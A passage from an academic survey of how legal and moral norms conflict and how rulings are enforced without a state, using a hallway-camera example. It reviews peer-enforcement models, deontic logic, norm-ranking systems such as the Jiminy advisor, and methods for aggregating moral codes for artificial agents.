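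Her reward is that Ben will stop wronging her too. Let $r$ be the share of the wrongs Dora would privately recognise that the mediator also condemns. Deterrence is worth $5r$ credits a week to Dora, or $45r$ over all later weeks if she discounts at the same rate as Ben. She should join if $45r$ is at least 5, so the mediator has to agree with her about only one grievance in nine. The general condition, where $\theta$ is the chance of a wrong in any week and $V$ the value of proper service, is

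$$r \;\ge\; \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\cdot\frac{(1-\theta)V-P}{\theta V}$$

Hadfield and Weingast call the rulings "sufficiently convergent" with the buyer's private standard when the condition holds. Patient people who expect frequent wrongs will support even rather poor rulings, because the alternative is no deterrence.

This explains why Dora would give something up to bring about deterrence. Once deterrence exists, she might still be tempted to sit out a particular boycott, but she joins in to show that she still supports the rulings. Nobody else can observe how well the rulings serve her, so if she keeps buying from Ben after a ruling against him, Ana and Ben will infer that she no longer finds the rulings worth supporting. They will then expect no effective boycotts in future, and Ben will go back to cheating both customers.

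Other theorists get the same result by having people punish anyone who fails to punish. Hadfield and Weingast exclude this, partly because it would need a shared standard for when punishment is due, which the buyers lack at the start.

Starting such an arrangement is harder than keeping it going. In the 2011 version of the game, one buyer begins a boycott alone, announces whose rulings she is following, and hopes that the other will join in the next period. If Ana starts the boycott, she has to give up two weeks of trade. She would need the mediator to share about 23 per cent of her grievances if she were certain that Dora would join, and about 47 per cent if she put the chance at one half. Dora still needs only 11 per cent. But Ana cannot pick a mediator who cares only about her complaints, because Dora would then stay out.

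Deterrence also depends on what Ben expects his neighbours to do. If he thinks each neighbour is 80 per cent likely to take part, his expected loss is 5.76 credits, less than the 6 he saves, so he cheats. Fairly small doubts can therefore undo deterrence when the full penalty is only slightly larger than the gain from cheating.

If there are only two buyers and punishment requires both, neither can leave it to the other. In a building with forty customers, each could hope that the rest would act. Hadfield and Weingast conjecture, but do not prove, that someone who skipped a boycott would still lose something, because her absence would make the others less confident in future boycotts. In a large crowd, however, one person's absence may go unnoticed. Experiments comparing peer and central punishment are directly relevant to this weakness.

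### Why such law tends to be public, clear, stable and general

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed features that rules need to count as law, including publicity, clarity and stability. Hadfield and Weingast reach a similar list by asking what a person must know before she joins a costly boycott.

She must know the ruling, and she must know that Ana and Ben know it, that they know she knows it, and so on. In other words, the ruling must be common knowledge. If the mediator wrote to each resident privately, they would all know the ruling, but none could be sure that the others did. A notice in the lobby works better because residents see one another reading it.

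The ruling must also give one answer. Suppose residents can reasonably disagree about whether the mediator's rule on consent covers a nod. If Dora then fails to boycott, Ana cannot tell whether Dora has lost faith in the mediator or has just read the rule differently. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that a legal order needs an authoritative steward, a recognised person or body that can settle such doubts for good. If two mediators issued conflicting rulings, Ana would again be unable to tell why Dora had not joined the boycott.

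Stability matters because boycotters give up credits first and benefit later. If the mediator reversed herself so often that each boycott provided only one week of deterrence, Dora would gain at most 4.5 credits for the 5 she gave up, so she would never take part.

The law has to be general because people's standards are private, so no mediator can list in advance every dispute that residents will care about. Dora must be able to reason from earlier rulings on cameras to, say, a doorbell with a microphone, and trust that the mediator will reason the same way. So she needs rules that apply to future conduct, that the mediator applies as announced, and that give the same result whoever applies them. She also needs a chance to explain her circumstances when a new kind of case arises, which is why the list includes open proceedings.

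The rulings must protect everyone whose help is essential to the punishment, a requirement Hadfield and Weingast call universality. This falls well short of equal treatment, because the law can ignore wrongs against peasants if a boycott by an elite is enough to deter wrongdoers. The visitor in the hallway buys nothing from Ben and so has no business to withhold, which means the mediator has a reason to protect visitors only as far as paying customers care about them. The model predicts no legal protection for a visitor whom no customer cares about, and any objection would have to come from A's moral code.

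Hadfield and Weingast's model assumes rulings that are public, free to consult and unambiguous, and the proof shows that such rulings can sustain punishment without a central enforcer. It doesn't show that vaguer or less open law must fail, so their 2014 article goes beyond the proof when it describes the listed attributes as necessary. They treat the harm done by ambiguity as a conjecture, and they do not model how an institution gains its position.

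### Iceland and Athens

Hadfield and Weingast's *Law without the State* (2012) reinterprets three cases from the earlier literature to show that this sort of law has existed. The cases are medieval Iceland, California during the gold rush, and the merchants of medieval Europe and the Muslim Mediterranean. The separation of rulings from enforcement is clearest in Iceland. From about 930, people from across the country met for two weeks every June at an assembly, the Althing. A council of 39 chieftains and their advisers reviewed and amended the laws. Every three years it also appointed a law speaker, who recited the laws from a rock at the centre of the site and clarified them when people were unsure.

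Hadfield and Weingast give the law speaker as an example of an authoritative steward. The recital also fits their requirement of common knowledge, because everyone who heard the law could see the others hearing it. But a man who won his case had to enforce the judgment himself, with whatever help he could find. The heaviest penalty, outlawry, took away the offender's legal protection, so anyone could kill him without liability. Kerekes and Williamson, in *Discovering Law*, describe the result as an elaborate legal system that guided conduct and resolved conflicts until 1262 without a coercive state.

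Classical Athens had far more government than Iceland, but Hadfield and Weingast count it as a legal order with no specialised enforcement agency. They developed the case with Federica Carugati in *Building Legal Order in Ancient Athens* (2015). Large juries of ordinary citizens decided cases, and private citizens brought most prosecutions. However, a board of officials, the Eleven, ran the prison and oversaw executions. Athens is therefore evidence that a legal order can manage with little central enforcement, but not that it can manage with none.

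These cases refute the claim that law cannot exist without a state that monopolises force. They are much weaker evidence for the mechanism in the game. An Icelander might have helped to punish an outlaw because, as the model implies, he expected the law to protect him later, but kinship, loyalty to a chieftain or hope of plunder would have produced the same behaviour. The scholars also interpreted well-known cases using a finished theory, so a good fit is not surprising. A stronger test would compare communities whose rulings were equally well enforced at first but differed in clarity or openness.

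Geloso and Leeson (2020), in *Are Anarcho-Capitalists Insane?*, compared data on height, wages and population growth across medieval Europe, and found that living standards in state-governed territories do not seem to have been higher than in Iceland. This removes one common reason to dismiss the Icelandic case, the doubt that people could live without a state and not be much worse off, though it does little to explain why Icelanders obeyed their laws. The arrangement eventually broke down. In its last decades a few powerful families fought for control of the country, and the Icelanders then submitted to the Norwegian king. Peer enforcement is presumably weakest when one wrongdoer has more force than everyone who might punish him.

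### Law and morality as patterns of sanctioning

Dora calculates her future gains before she punishes anyone. *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) holds instead that people mostly act on a learned sense of what someone like them does in a situation like this one. On this account, a norm, whether legal or moral, exists where a community has a conventional pattern of sanctioning that encourages some conduct and discourages the alternatives.

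Norms differ in how explicit they are and how they change. People follow and enforce many norms that they could not state precisely, and these shift gradually as behaviour and reactions shift. Other norms are put into words, which people can quote, dispute and amend. Law is explicit in this way, and it has recognised procedures for change.

If explicitness alone distinguished law from morality, some moral norms would be classed as law. A's members can state their prohibition in one sentence, but nobody has the power to repeal it. The procedure for change therefore matters more to the distinction, as it did for Hart. Explicitness is more helpful in explaining disputes *within* a moral code. A's members agree on the words "without consent" but disagree about whether a nod counts as consent, because that depends on an unstated sense of how people behave in hallways.

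Both theories leave punishment to individuals, but they differ on how quickly a new ruling would change behaviour. A clear and credible ruling could do so within weeks if residents calculate as Dora does, but residents who rely on learned patterns may keep reacting to recordings as before until they have seen enough neighbours behave differently.

### Learning to punish

In 2020, Köster, Hadfield-Menell, Gillian Hadfield, Joel Leibo and others published *Silly Rules Improve the Capacity of Agents to Learn Stable Enforcement and Compliance Behaviors*, an experiment on how artificial agents could learn such patterns of sanctioning. A journal version, *Spurious Normativity Enhances Learning of Compliance and Enforcement Behavior in Artificial Agents*, followed in 2022.

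The agents move around a simulated landscape, eat berries for reward and learn by trial and error. One kind of berry is poisonous, but the harm appears only after a delay, so an agent has trouble connecting it with the berry. The researchers compared three conditions: no taboo, a taboo on the poisonous berry, and taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. The taboo on the harmless berry is the "silly rule" of the title. An agent that ate a taboo berry acquired a mark that others could see. Agents could punish one another, gaining reward for punishing a marked agent and losing reward for punishing an unmarked one.

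Agents learned to avoid the poison better when eating it was taboo, because punishment followed soon after the act while illness came late. When the silly rule was added, agents learned to punish and comply faster and more stably, because two taboos led to more violations early on and so gave agents more practice at punishing. The population also earned more overall, an advantage that the 2020 paper reports for the middle stages of learning. Tests in the journal version of what individual agents had learned at different stages showed that compliance depends on enforcement, since an agent has little reason to avoid a taboo berry until others have learned to punish those who eat it.

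This suggests that in the hallway, a rule with no value of its own, perhaps about the colour of a camera's status light, could help new camera agents learn to enforce the rule on consent. But the simulation supplies a common classification and a motive to punish, which are what Hadfield and Weingast set out to explain. The mark shows every agent who has offended, so there are no private standards to reconcile, and the reward means that agents gain from punishing instead of losing by it. The results concern how agents learn to enforce rules once they have this classification and motive.

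### One law in many controllers

Software designers can also spread enforcement across a society without relying on anyone's willingness to punish. In law-governed interaction, which the computer scientist Naftaly Minsky developed, each agent sends and receives messages through a trusted controller. All the controllers in a group hold the same explicit law. When an agent tries to send a message, its controller checks the law and a record of the agent's state, then forwards, changes or blocks the message. The method can serve large groups because the controller doesn't need a central server to do this.

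Enforcement happens in many places, but the agents have no say in it, so the method is a form of regimentation, closer to the locked shutter than to the boycott. Ben's controller could refuse to pass on any recording that lacked a record of the visitor's consent, whatever Ben or his neighbours thought of the rule. The controller would not stop his camera from filming and storing the footage, because the law governs only what passes between agents. A's members, who object to the recording itself, could still blame him for it.

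### State coercion and refusal to enforce

Modern states do punish, and an inspector could deter Ben without any help from his customers. A guaranteed fine of 7 credits next week would cost him 6.3 in today's terms, more than the 6 he saves by cheating. Hadfield and Weingast accept that the state transforms legal order but deny that law depends on the state. They also believe that state force alone cannot keep a legal order stable, because robust legal orders depend on social sanctions and routine voluntary compliance. Econlib summarises a later, stronger version of the claim, that a government cannot sustain law at all without mutual expectations and self-enforcement.

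Hadfield and Weingast also warn about central power. A classification institution that depends on people like Dora has to keep its rulings public, stable and reasonably general, or she will stop taking part. A government that could enforce anything it liked would not have that constraint. The argument is suggestive, but they have not modelled a government enforcer, and they say such models are still needed. The claim is most convincing in a modest form, that official enforcement depends partly on individuals. If the inspector catches Ben only half the time, the fine has to double to have the same effect, and how often she catches him will depend partly on whether residents report what they see.

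A harder problem for this view is that people may reject a ruling on moral grounds. This could happen if Dora were replaced by Carl, who belongs to B and thinks residents are obliged to record. If the mediator condemns recording without consent, a boycott requires Carl to punish Ben for doing what Carl regards as Ben's duty. The buyers in the model never face this conflict, because they are indifferent to wrongs against others and do not approve of them. If acting against his conscience is as bad for Carl as losing 10 credits, the mediator must agree with him on a third of his own grievances, instead of a ninth, to win him over. If it is worse than losing 40, even a mediator who agreed with him on all of them could not.

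Hadfield and Weingast can answer that convergence concerns the rulings taken together. Carl might support a mediator he thinks is wrong about cameras because she also condemns missed deliveries and stolen parcels. If the threat works, he will also rarely have to carry it out. But deterring Ben stops recordings that Carl believes the building needs, a loss Carl bears every week.

Their 2014 article accepts that if private standards are too diverse, there may be no set of rulings that everyone essential to enforcement will support. A well-designed legal system can also fail if people are unsure whether others will follow it or keep to their old norms. How often this happens is an empirical question, but the model implies a limit on what a mediator without inspectors can do. She can rule effectively against theft, which both groups condemn. She may do better not to order punishment for recording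 and to leave A and B to their own codes, because if half the building ignored an order to boycott, people would also lose confidence in her other rulings.

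## The view that conflicts are settled by ranking norms

In the second version of the hallway case, Ben's camera agent has to decide whether to record the next person who walks in. The statute forbids recording and B's code requires it, so the agent cannot obey both. Many logicians and computer scientists treat this as a problem of reasoning. They write legal and moral norms in one formal language, work out which of them apply, and use a priority ordering, or ranking, to determine which of two conflicting norms prevails.

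### Why a simple logic of obligation fails

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies obligation, permission and prohibition. Its best-known system, standard deontic logic, adds to ordinary logic an operator $O$, meaning "it is obligatory that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* sets out its principles, including these:

- K: $O(p \to q) \to (Op \to Oq)$. If it is obligatory that $p$ implies $q$, and $p$ is obligatory, then $q$ is obligatory too.
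- D: $Op \to \neg O\neg p$. If something is obligatory, its opposite is not.
- RM: if $p \to q$ is a truth of logic, then $Op \to Oq$. Whatever follows logically from an obligatory thing is itself obligatory.

Let $r$ stand for "Ben records". B's code gives $Or$ and the statute gives $O\neg r$. By D, $Or$ implies $\neg O\neg r$, which contradicts the statute. An accurate description of the hallway is therefore inconsistent in this logic.

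Dropping D removes that contradiction but leads to a worse result:

1. $Or$ (B's code)
2. $O\neg r$ (the statute)
3. $\neg r \to (r \to q)$ (a truth of ordinary logic, whatever $q$ is)
4. $O(r \to q)$ (from 2 and 3, by RM)
5. $Oq$ (from 4 and 1, by K)

Since $q$ can be any statement, this one disagreement about cameras makes everything obligatory, so Ben is obliged both to flood the lift and not to flood it.

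This follows from the usual interpretation of the logic, in which a statement is obligatory if it holds in every acceptable world, meaning every possible situation in which nobody breaks an obligation. No world is acceptable under both the statute and B's code, because Ben would have to both record and not record. With no acceptable worlds, any statement trivially holds in all of them, so every statement is obligatory. D requires that at least one acceptable world exists.

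Goble (2009), in *Normative Conflicts and The Logic of 'Ought'*, also starts from the problem that normative conflicts seem common but are impossible in standard deontic logic. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013) write in *Deontic Logic* that this makes the early systems unsuitable for analysing normative reasoning. They add that "standard" has become a misnomer because logicians no longer treat the system as a standard.

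A defender of D could reply that "obligatory" should mean what Ben ought to do, taking everything into account. D is then plausible, since Ben can't follow advice both to record and not to record. But then neither the statute nor B's code can appear in the logic as a statement of what is obligatory. Each is only a reason for a verdict, and the logic also needs a way to get from the reasons to the verdict.

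### Three repairs

One repair is to index each obligation to its source. Let $O_L \neg r$ mean "according to the law, Ben must not record" and $O_B\, r$ mean "according to B's code, Ben must record". If K and D apply only within a single source, the two statements are consistent. Each can also be true or false. Broersen and colleagues use the term "normative proposition" for a statement of what ought to be done according to some norms. They distinguish it from the norm itself, which on one common view is neither true nor false. Indexing records the conflict accurately, but it doesn't settle whether Ben's agent should switch the camera on. It also fails if one source contradicts itself, as a code that demands both privacy and vigilance might.

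Another repair lets exceptions defeat norms. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a professional who must keep a client's confidences but may break them if the client threatens somebody. It represents these exceptions as permissions, which override the obligation in the cases they cover. This reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that new information can remove conclusions as well as add them. If the ban on recording had an exception for break-ins, Ben's agent would conclude that it must stay off, then withdraw that conclusion when someone forced the front door. Exceptions work well for cases somebody has foreseen, but no drafter can list every exception, and B's members will not accept that their code contains an exception for every statute they dislike.

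The remaining repair is to rank the norms. Broersen and colleagues call a priority relation on norms an intuitively appealing way to model how conflicts are resolved. Some logics avoid ranking by applying one policy to every conflict. Glavaničová and Pascucci (2020), in *A Realistic View on Normative Conflicts*, describe three such systems by Kulicki and Trypuz. When norms conflict over an option, the pessimistic system treats it as forbidden, the optimistic one as obligatory, and the neutral one as neither. Under the pessimistic policy Ben must leave the camera off, and under the optimistic one he must record. None of these policies depends on who issued the norms or why they matter. Under the pessimistic policy, a group whose code mostly prohibits things will prevail over a group whose code mostly requires them, so the policy has much the same effect as a ranking that nobody has defended.

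### How law ranks its own rules

Legal systems have dealt with conflicting rules for a very long time, and lawyers have three traditional principles for doing so:

- A rule from a higher source prevails over one from a lower source (*lex superior*), so a national statute beats a city by-law.
- A later rule prevails over an earlier one (*lex posterior*).
- A specific rule prevails over a general one (*lex specialis*).

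These principles can conflict. Suppose parliament banned recording in all shared buildings in 2020, and in 2024 the city council required cameras in the hallways of large blocks. The council's by-law is later and more specific, but the ban comes from a higher source. Lawyers would normally let the ban prevail, because otherwise a council could undo an act of parliament by writing a newer and narrower rule. When an old specific statute conflicts with a new general one from the same parliament, the answer is less predictable. A court may have to decide what the legislature intended, but its decision settles which rule everyone must follow.

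The ranking also covers permissions. Liao and colleagues credit the legal theorist Eugenio Bulygin with the observation that once a higher authority permits something, a lower authority can no longer prohibit it. If parliament had expressly allowed residents to record, a council ban would be void.

None of this transfers easily to a conflict between law and a moral code. Group A is not a lower authority in the legal hierarchy, so an express legal permission does not void its prohibition. B's code has no date of enactment to compare with the statute's. A modeller can compare how specific the rules are, but lawyers prefer the specific rule largely because they assume that one lawmaker wrote both rules and meant the narrower one as an exception. The statute and B's code come from different sources. A modeller who wants to rank law against morality therefore has to take the ranking from elsewhere.

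### The same hallway under two rankings

A simple procedure is enough to show how much depends on that ranking. The agent lists every norm whose conditions hold, starts at the top of the ranking, and adopts each obligation unless it conflicts with one already adopted. Take the version in which the law forbids recording, and suppose that a visitor who has not consented walks in:

| | Law ranks above B's code | B's code ranks above law |
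|---|---|---|
| Norms that apply to Ben | The legal ban; B's duty to record | The legal ban; B's duty to record |
| Adopted first | Do not record | Record |
| Considered next | Record: rejected as incompatible | Do not record: rejected as incompatible |
| What the camera does | Stays off | Records |
| Likely reaction | B's members blame Ben | An inspector may fine Ben, and A's members blame him |

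Both columns use the same facts and norms, and the reasoning is valid in both. The outcomes are opposite only because the norms are ranked differently.

"Morality above law" is also too coarse a ranking for a resident who belongs to both groups, because it doesn't rank the groups' codes against each other. If A's code ranks above B's and both rank above the law, the camera stays off for this visitor but records one who consents. If B's code ranks first, the camera records both visitors. The resident needs a ranking for every pair of norms that might conflict.

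*Springdrift* (2026) describes software for running long-lived agents built on language models, including an experimental component that ranks normative statements in 14 levels. Ethical and moral statements have the highest score, 6000. Legal, professional and safety considerations come below them in that order, and aesthetic ones are at the bottom with 500. Each statement is also marked as required, as something the agent ought to do, or as indifferent. Fixed rules then resolve conflicts. Demands for impossible actions are dropped, a higher level overrides a lower one, and within a level "required" takes precedence over "ought". The rules come from the philosopher Lawrence Becker's reconstruction of Stoic ethics. *Springdrift* uses this reconstruction because its structure could be formalised, and does not claim that Stoicism is uniquely correct.

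If Ben's agent used this ranking, the result would depend on how B's norm was labelled. As a moral requirement, it would override the ban and the camera would record. But B's members want recordings for safety, and as a safety requirement it would rank below the law, so the camera would stay off. If A's and B's norms were both labelled moral requirements, they would have the same level and strength, and the rules for comparing levels and strengths would not determine which one prevails.

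### Breaking a norm for the sake of its purpose

Ranking whole codes is crude, because the best norm to follow can change with the circumstances. Liao and colleagues cite an alternative by the computer scientists Trevor Bench-Capon and Sanjay Modgil (2017), in which agents rank the values that norms serve. An agent lists its possible actions and considers how others might act at the same time. It then builds arguments for and against each action, based on the values each combination of actions would promote or damage. An argument survives an attack if the agent ranks its value above the attacking argument's value.

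Their main example is the British rule that drivers keep to the left, which serves both progress and safety. A stationary vehicle blocks the lane. If the driver continues or only slows down, they will hit it. Stopping is safe but gets the driver nowhere. The driver could break the rule by moving into the right-hand lane or mounting the pavement. If a car is coming the other way, changing lanes risks a head-on collision, and most drivers will stop. If the road is clear, changing lanes restores progress without endangering anyone, while there might be pedestrians on the pavement. The driver can therefore use this reasoning to decide both when to break the rule and how best to break it.

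The same norms can look different under different rankings of values. Bench-Capon and Modgil compare Aesop's ant, who refuses food to the grasshopper that played all summer, with the father in the parable who takes back his prodigal son. Both have worked while someone else wasted time. The ant is justified in refusing if justice ranks above the grasshopper's life, and the father is justified in welcoming his son if mercy ranks above justice.

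Proponents of ranking norms offer this reasoning partly as an alternative to regimentation, which makes violations impossible. Bollards that keep vehicles out of a park to protect visitors will also block an ambulance when a visitor has a heart attack, which defeats their purpose. In a closed system, regimentation has the advantage that a designer can sometimes prove that a forbidden state will never occur. However, the proof covers only the situations in the designer's model, and an agent in a real building will meet others. Some theorists add that a rule nobody can break is more like a rule of a game than a norm.

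In the hallway, a locked shutter would enforce the ban even while someone was attacking a visitor by the lift. An agent that understood the ban as a protection of privacy could weigh privacy against the visitor's safety. It could also choose how to violate the ban, for instance by sending live pictures to the emergency services without keeping a copy.

If all that matters is that safety ranks above privacy, any gain in safety, however slight, justifies recording. B's members believe that cameras make the building a little safer every day, so on their view the exception would apply every day. An evening with an attack differs from an ordinary one in how much safety is at stake. Bench-Capon and Modgil compare values in pairs and leave the degree to which an action promotes a value to later work, so a camera agent would need more than their ranking to distinguish the two evenings.

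*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) describes an agent that hears possibly conflicting statements about what is allowed. A calculus resolves them so that the agent never believes an action to have two incompatible statuses. The agent's plans check these beliefs before acting, and an action never runs if the agent has inferred that it is prohibited. This design falls between a locked shutter and an agent free to disobey, because the agent reasons about which norm holds but cannot break the norm it settles on. Norms only constrain the agent and do not motivate it to do anything, so an obligation reduces to a permission. An agent built this way could respect A's prohibition, but B's duty would only permit it to record, and it would need some other goal to make it switch the camera on.

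### The Jiminy advisor

Liao and colleagues try to use ranking as little as possible. Their Jiminy advisor recommends what a device should do when its stakeholders disagree. Each stakeholder supplies its norms in advance. Liao and colleagues do not assume one overall ranking of stakeholders or values, because the stakeholders may never agree on one. They compare this with international law, which does not rank independent countries.

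The advisor turns norms into arguments. An argument starts from observed facts and applies norms until it reaches a conclusion, such as "the device should protect privacy". Arguments with incompatible conclusions attack each other. The advisor looks for sets of arguments that contain no internal attacks and answer every attack from outside. If all such sets lead to compatible obligations, the advisor recommends them. If not, there is a moral dilemma.

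The 2023 article's example is a smart speaker that has picked up information about a grave danger to society. Its stakeholders are the user, the manufacturer and the law. The advisor works through four levels and can stop as soon as the dilemma disappears:

1. It considers each stakeholder alone. The user's norms favour protecting privacy, the manufacturer's favour collecting data without permission, and the law's favour legal compliance. In the example, each of these conflicts with the other two.
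2. It puts all the arguments together, so that they can defeat one another. Two options remain: collect the data and report the danger, or protect privacy.
3. It combines the norms themselves, which can create arguments that no stakeholder could make alone. The manufacturer's norms establish that a company registered in Norway does business there, and the law requires such businesses to follow EU data protection rules. The resulting duty makes matters worse, and there are now three options.
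4. It applies rules that rank stakeholders by context. If the device collects data, the law outranks the manufacturer. If there is a danger, the law also outranks the user, but if there is none, the user outranks the law. The advisor now recommends obeying the law, including the data protection rules, and reporting the danger.

The third level is the most original part, because it can end a dispute without favouring either side. In a variation of the example, the law permits the company not to protect privacy, instead of requiring it to follow the data protection rules. This permission defeats both the arguments for privacy and those for collecting data without consent, without ranking the stakeholders.

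Something similar could happen in the hallway. Suppose the statute classifies shared hallways as no-recording zones, and B's code allows residents to leave their cameras off in such zones. Ben can then obey the law without breaking his group's code, because B accepts the exception. The exception depends on both rules, since B's code alone doesn't establish that the hallway is a no-recording zone, and the statute alone doesn't excuse anyone from B's duty to record. A mediator who looked only at the positions "record" and "do not record" would miss this exception.

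If B's code has no such exception, the advisor has to go to the fourth level, which raises the earlier question again. Liao and colleagues take the ranking rules as given and say only that their source depends on the domain. They do prevent a stakeholder from using its own contested opinion to trigger a rule in its own favour. But people can still dispute whether the trigger applies, for example whether a stranger in the hallway counts as a danger. The rules may also leave several incompatible recommendations, or none, and the device might then choose for itself.

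An earlier version ranked values instead of stakeholders, and had the further problem that it ranked single values when the decision required comparing sets of them. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) describes a hypothetical house with internal cameras that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. The legal argument for calling the police promotes health and legality. The family's and manufacturer's arguments against it promote health, responsibility, privacy, autonomy and the good of the customer. Everyone accepts the same ranking, with legality at the top and health at the bottom, but that ranking doesn't determine how the house should compare the two sets.

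Under what the paper calls the democratic principle, one set of values is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it contains one that ranks at least as high. Legality ranks at least as high as every value in the other set, so the house calls the police. Under the elitist principle, one set is at least as good as another if the other contains some value that ranks no higher than anything in the first. Both sets contain health, the lowest value, so they tie. Stakeholders with the same priorities could therefore disagree about what the house should do if they use different principles.

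Jiminy is supported by proofs and worked examples, so how people would receive its recommendations remains unknown. Its best practical feature may be that it can explain them. Ana could ask why the camera stayed on and trace the answer through the arguments to a particular norm or ranking rule, which she could then dispute. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which develops a way to build norms into agents that learn from rewards, makes a similar point about argumentation and human understanding. The University of Luxembourg lists two later systems, DJ4ME and Dialogue Jiminy. Pardo, van der Torre and Yu discuss Jiminy alongside dialogues for moral persuasion, in which a stakeholder could presumably change its mind instead of being outranked.

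Jiminy also assumes that all stakeholders share one set of observed facts. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) relaxes this kind of assumption by letting norms depend on what agents believe. A's code could then forbid recording a visitor if the resident believes the visitor hasn't consented. The logic also allows norms about when other norms apply, which could express "if someone is in danger, the duty of privacy lapses". But stating such a norm precisely doesn't give A and B a reason to accept it.

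### When people disagree about the ranking

Law can settle its conflicts by ranking because people recognise the ranking as part of the law. A lawyer who loses on *lex superior* may think the statute foolish, but will seldom deny that it outranks the by-law. A and B share no such ranking. Their dispute is largely about whether consent matters more than safety, as A believes, so any ranking of the two restates either A's position or B's. If a further rule were added for choosing between the rankings, they would disagree about that rule instead. In law, a court with the last word ends such disputes, but rival moral codes have no such court.

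Ranking still has a use in morality. A single code can contain a ranking, and A's members may all agree that saving a life matters more than obtaining consent. Groups with different codes may also share part of a ranking. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest finding a society's value orderings in its court decisions and moral stories. They accept that several orderings may fit the same evidence, and that giving all agents one of these would impose the designer's morality. Such methods might show that A and B both put life above property, but they are unlikely to reveal a shared view on cameras, because the two groups disagree about them.

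One reply is that each agent can have its own ranking. Broersen and colleagues describe a design in which a benevolent agent puts norms above its own desires and an egocentric agent does not, and the same method could represent a resident who puts B's code above the law. Ben can then decide what to do, but he still disagrees with Ana, who has a different ranking. Private rankings also make the society harder to predict, because the neighbours can no longer work out what Ben's camera will do from the published law and B's well-known code alone. They also need to know his ranking, so each agent again needs a separate model, which a single formal language seemed to make unnecessary. A camera owned by the whole building would still need one ranking, and no resident is entitled to supply it.

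The other reply is that every agent should rank the legal system first. The neighbours could then predict that all cameras would be off while the ban is in force, and a change in the statute would change their behaviour from a known date. But this ranking has no effect in the first version of the case, where the law permits recording without requiring it, so A's and B's norms still conflict. Legislators could close the gap by regulating every matter on which moral codes differ, but this would considerably restrict freedom.

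Legal priority also rules out the justified violations that Bench-Capon and Modgil had in mind, unless the law provides for them. Ben's agent could record the attack near the lift only if the statute included a general defence of necessity.

How serious these problems are depends on what the ranking is supposed to mean. "Obey the law first" is defensible as an instruction to devices, and a member of B could accept it while campaigning against the ban. It is much less plausible as a claim about morality. That claim would imply that recording became wrong on the day the ban took effect and will become right again on the day it is repealed, and Hart found this kind of moral change by announcement paradoxical. The claim would also leave B's members unable to say that the ban itself is a moral mistake. The residents could instead vote on a ranking, but they would need a fair way to combine their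 codes and a reason for the losing side to accept the result.

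## Merging moral codes into one, or leaving them to differ

Voting on a ranking is one form of aggregation, which turns several moral codes into one collective code. The residents could also talk or bargain until they agreed on a code. A designer could derive one from the values people hold, or each group could get seats in an assembly that decides for everyone. Some theorists reject the goal of a single code. They would let A and B keep their own codes and look only for shared ways to handle disputes between them.

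### Agreeing on a code

*Dialogues on moral theories* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2018) describes a dialogue in which agents propose moral codes for their whole society. Each proposal contains rules and a ranking for cases where the rules conflict. The model also gives each proposal a score for each agent, which measures how well that agent would do under the proposed code. A fixed test selects one proposal in each round, and the dialogue ends when no agent has another to make.

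One test selects the code with the highest total. The maximin test, which the political philosopher John Rawls made famous, selects the code whose worst-off agent does best. A code passes the test of Pareto efficiency if no other proposal would make someone better off and nobody worse off. Governatori and colleagues apply the tests to three people arguing about tax:

| Code | High earner | Tax evader | Low earner | Total |
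|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Punish evasion severely, subsidise the poor | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Subsidise the poor, shorten prison terms for tax fraud | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Give tax evaders an amnesty | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Severe punishment has the highest total, and maximin selects the shorter prison terms. Governatori and colleagues report that the Pareto test selects the amnesty, but by their own definition all three proposals pass it, since any switch from one to another makes somebody worse off. Only the amnesty improves on the current rules without making anyone worse off. In the hallway, such a test would leave the cameras as they are, because banning them if they are running would make B's members worse off, and turning them on if they are off would make A's members worse off.

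The dialogue therefore requires someone to determine how well each agent does under each code. The total and maximin tests also require comparing one agent's numbers with another's. The agents must agree on a test beforehand, because different tests can select different codes.

Nallur and Collier, in *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems* (2019), replace the fixed test with bargaining. Their software agents would play a long tournament of different games, some cooperative and some competitive, and propose rules of behaviour to one another. The agents need a way to simulate the consequences of their actions, the ability to recognise one another from game to game, and a protocol for proposing and accepting rules. They keep to the rules they have accepted, and a process modelled on evolution removes codes that serve their holders badly. The code that most agents hold at the end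 counts as the ethics of that society, although Nallur and Collier expect several codes to emerge.

Nallur and Collier describe work in progress and report no results, so we don't know whether such agents would converge. They say the outcome depends partly on each agent's negotiating strength. If Ben controlled the building's internet connection, A's members might accept his cameras to stay online themselves, and their agreement would be little evidence of whether recording is right. They also admit that the agents might settle on a code that people find unpalatable. To prevent this, they suggest a grammar in which the agents cannot state certain rules, so a designer has to decide in advance which rules are unacceptable.

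### Computing a code from values

A designer who already knows what a society values could skip the bargaining. Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, start with a list of candidate norms, including which of them are incompatible, and a ranking of values. For each value $v$ and action $a$, the designer supplies two numbers between −1 and 1: $\alpha_v^+(a)$, for how praiseworthy it is to perform the action, and $\alpha_v^-(a)$, for how praiseworthy it is to skip it. An obligation to perform the action then promotes the value to the degree

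$$\frac{\alpha_v^+(a)-\alpha_v^-(a)}{2}$$

A prohibition gets the obligation's number with the opposite sign, and a permission gets a fraction of that number. The method multiplies each number by the weight of the value, adds up the results, and looks for the compatible set of norms with the highest score.

Suppose recording without consent scores −1 for privacy and 0.6 for safety, while refraining scores 1 for privacy and −0.6 for safety. The higher-ranked value has a weight of 2 and the other a weight of 1, as in Serramia and colleagues' running example. If privacy ranks first, a prohibition on recording scores $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 0.6 = 1.4$ and an obligation to record scores −1.4. If safety ranks first, the obligation scores $2 \times 0.6 - 1 \times 1 = 0.2$ and the prohibition −0.2. The method applies either ranking consistently, but A and B disagree about the ranking itself. Serramia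 and colleagues state that they assume the society's values are known.

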